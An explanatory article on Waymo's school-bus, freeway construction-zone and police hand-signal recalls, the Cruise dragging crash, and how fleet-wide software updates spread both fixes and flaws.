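Engineers found the conflict in October while investigating a rise in violations. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all already updated when Waymo filed it. The last car was updated 56 days after the first known case. At the rate NHTSA gave, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

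The school district in Austin had counted 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Washington Times reported that five of the 19 came after Waymo had told the district about a software update, although some of those cars may not yet have received it. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

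On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Three days later, the company said its November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But by 12 December, Austin officials had pointed to at least three incidents after the update was complete (The Washington Times, 2025).

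### Violations after the fix

One later incident had a cause that the recall did not address. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

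The new priority rule could not help here, because a person had given the car wrong information. A simulation in which the remote assistant always answered correctly would not have revealed the problem either. Engineers could add scenarios with wrong answers, and have the car consult a second assistant when the first contradicts its cameras. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had asked when a remote assistant may let a car proceed past a stopped bus. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

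On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

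Even if most of the violations happened after the fix, they could have become less frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks. For example, if 40 violations occurred in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 36 school weeks, the weekly rate fell by more than 60%, but cars that Waymo had reported as repaired still committed 60 violations. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change.

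Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). At the autumn 2025 rate of about one citation every three school days, the fleet would have received about 30 over the roughly 90 school days from April to early November, so the absence of any is fairly strong evidence of improvement. Citations are an imperfect count, though, because police or a school district have to notice a violation and decide to issue one. Waymo's claim is also compatible with NHTSA's, because the violations may have continued through the winter after an inadequate fix in November 2025 and stopped only after a later one.

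Wilson's article also places all 19 Austin violations after the update. That cannot be right, because Topka's email mentioned the same number only a week after the update was complete.

Waymo argues that recall procedures do not suit software that a company improves continuously. It has a point, because it owned every affected car and had no customers to notify. But the recall made the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles public, and it gave NHTSA a specific claim to check a year later.

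### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

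The affected software dates from March 2022, so the gap was probably long-standing rather than introduced by a recent update. Waymo began installing a remedy on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. A day after three cars entered a construction zone, another used the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"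 warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too, and that the California pause was its second there that year.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls:

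| | June 2026 | November 2026, closed lanes | November 2026, manual traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 | 4,488 |
| Failure | Cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals |
| Remedy | Software, installed by 29 June | No freeway trips; software still in development on 30 November | Software, installed before the filing |

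The count of 4,488 vehicles comes from Rivers and covers the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives the June figure, 3,871.

Keeping cars off freeways is a crude remedy but easy to verify, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. After one of its cars drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo similarly restricted operations that same day in places and weather with a risk of flooding (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but told Waymo that it still had to describe the final remedy.

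Waymo declined to suspend service near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. It could argue that human drivers would make many of those trips instead, and that they also pass stopped school buses. That argument is weaker while Waymo cannot show that its own cars no longer do so.

### Where each problem escaped

Waymo has not published the tests it ran before these releases, so the second column below is inferred from what happened on the road.

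| Problem | Probable point of escape | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Test too easy | A test that ends when the car stops cannot show that it will set off too early |
| School bus, January 2026 | Fix too narrow | The remedy changed the car's priorities but did not protect against a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| Ramp closures, April 2026 | Scenario missing | The cars did not recognise closure signs on ramps |
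| Cones, May 2026 | Fix too narrow | Better information about closures did not stop cars from driving between cones |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Fix too narrow, response too slow | Freeway driving continued for almost six weeks after the first incident in the recall |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | Scenario family too narrow | Staying stopped for a bus and for a police officer are similar tasks |

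The last row suggests how Waymo could have learned more from the school-bus recall. In both cases, the car has to wait until whoever stopped it lets it go. A scenario family based on that rule would include school buses, police officers, crossing guards and road workers with stop signs. Testing only with school buses might confirm that the first fault was fixed but miss the second.

Waymo found the first school bus case on the day it happened but took another 38 days to decide on a fix, so slow detection was not the main problem. In autumn 2026, it either identified the early closed-lane incidents late or did not consider them serious enough to stop freeway driving, which it had done in May.

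Cruise's crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is an older example of a missing scenario. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, but Cruise had not prepared the system for a person trapped under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

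Cruise also failed to tell regulators clearly what had happened. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate, Cruise staff tried to show officials a video without mentioning the dragging, but connection problems interrupted the playback. Regulators need to know about the dragging to ask whether the fix covers it.

### One fix or one flaw for the whole fleet

Supporters of automated driving point out that a whole fleet can learn from a single event. A driver fined for passing a school bus may drive more carefully afterwards, but other drivers learn nothing from it. Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days, but the drivers of the other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin cannot be updated this way. A company can also keep the scenario in its library and test every later software version against it to check that the fix still works.

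The same uniformity spreads mistakes across a fleet, whereas thousands of human drivers do not start making the same new mistake in the same week. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software in both mispredicted how the truck would move. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after the two collisions. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May 2026 show the same pattern.

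Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from common flaws. Suppose an update introduces a flaw that causes one dangerous event per 100,000 miles. If every car in a fleet that drives two million miles a week had the update, the company would expect 20 events in the first week. If only 5% of the cars had it, the company would expect one event a week and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three weeks. For a flaw that causes one event per ten million miles, the same small group would need almost six years to reach that 95% chance. The trial also has to include the conditions in which a flaw could appear, and cars that test an update in July will meet few school buses.

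Waymo's low injury rate includes the effects of its bad updates, which suggests that updating has done more good than harm so far. The rate is weaker evidence about the next update, because all cars with the same version share its flaws, so the number of past releases matters as well as the number of miles. If a company has made 50 releases without a disastrous one, and each carried the same independent risk, the upper 95% confidence limit on that risk is still almost 6% per release.

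A company can reduce this risk by keeping the previous version ready to restore. When a fault first appears with a new release, as it did in August 2025, restoring the earlier version removes it before engineers have found the cause. The cars would also lose the new release's improvements, so the company has to judge which version is more dangerous to run until the fault is fixed.
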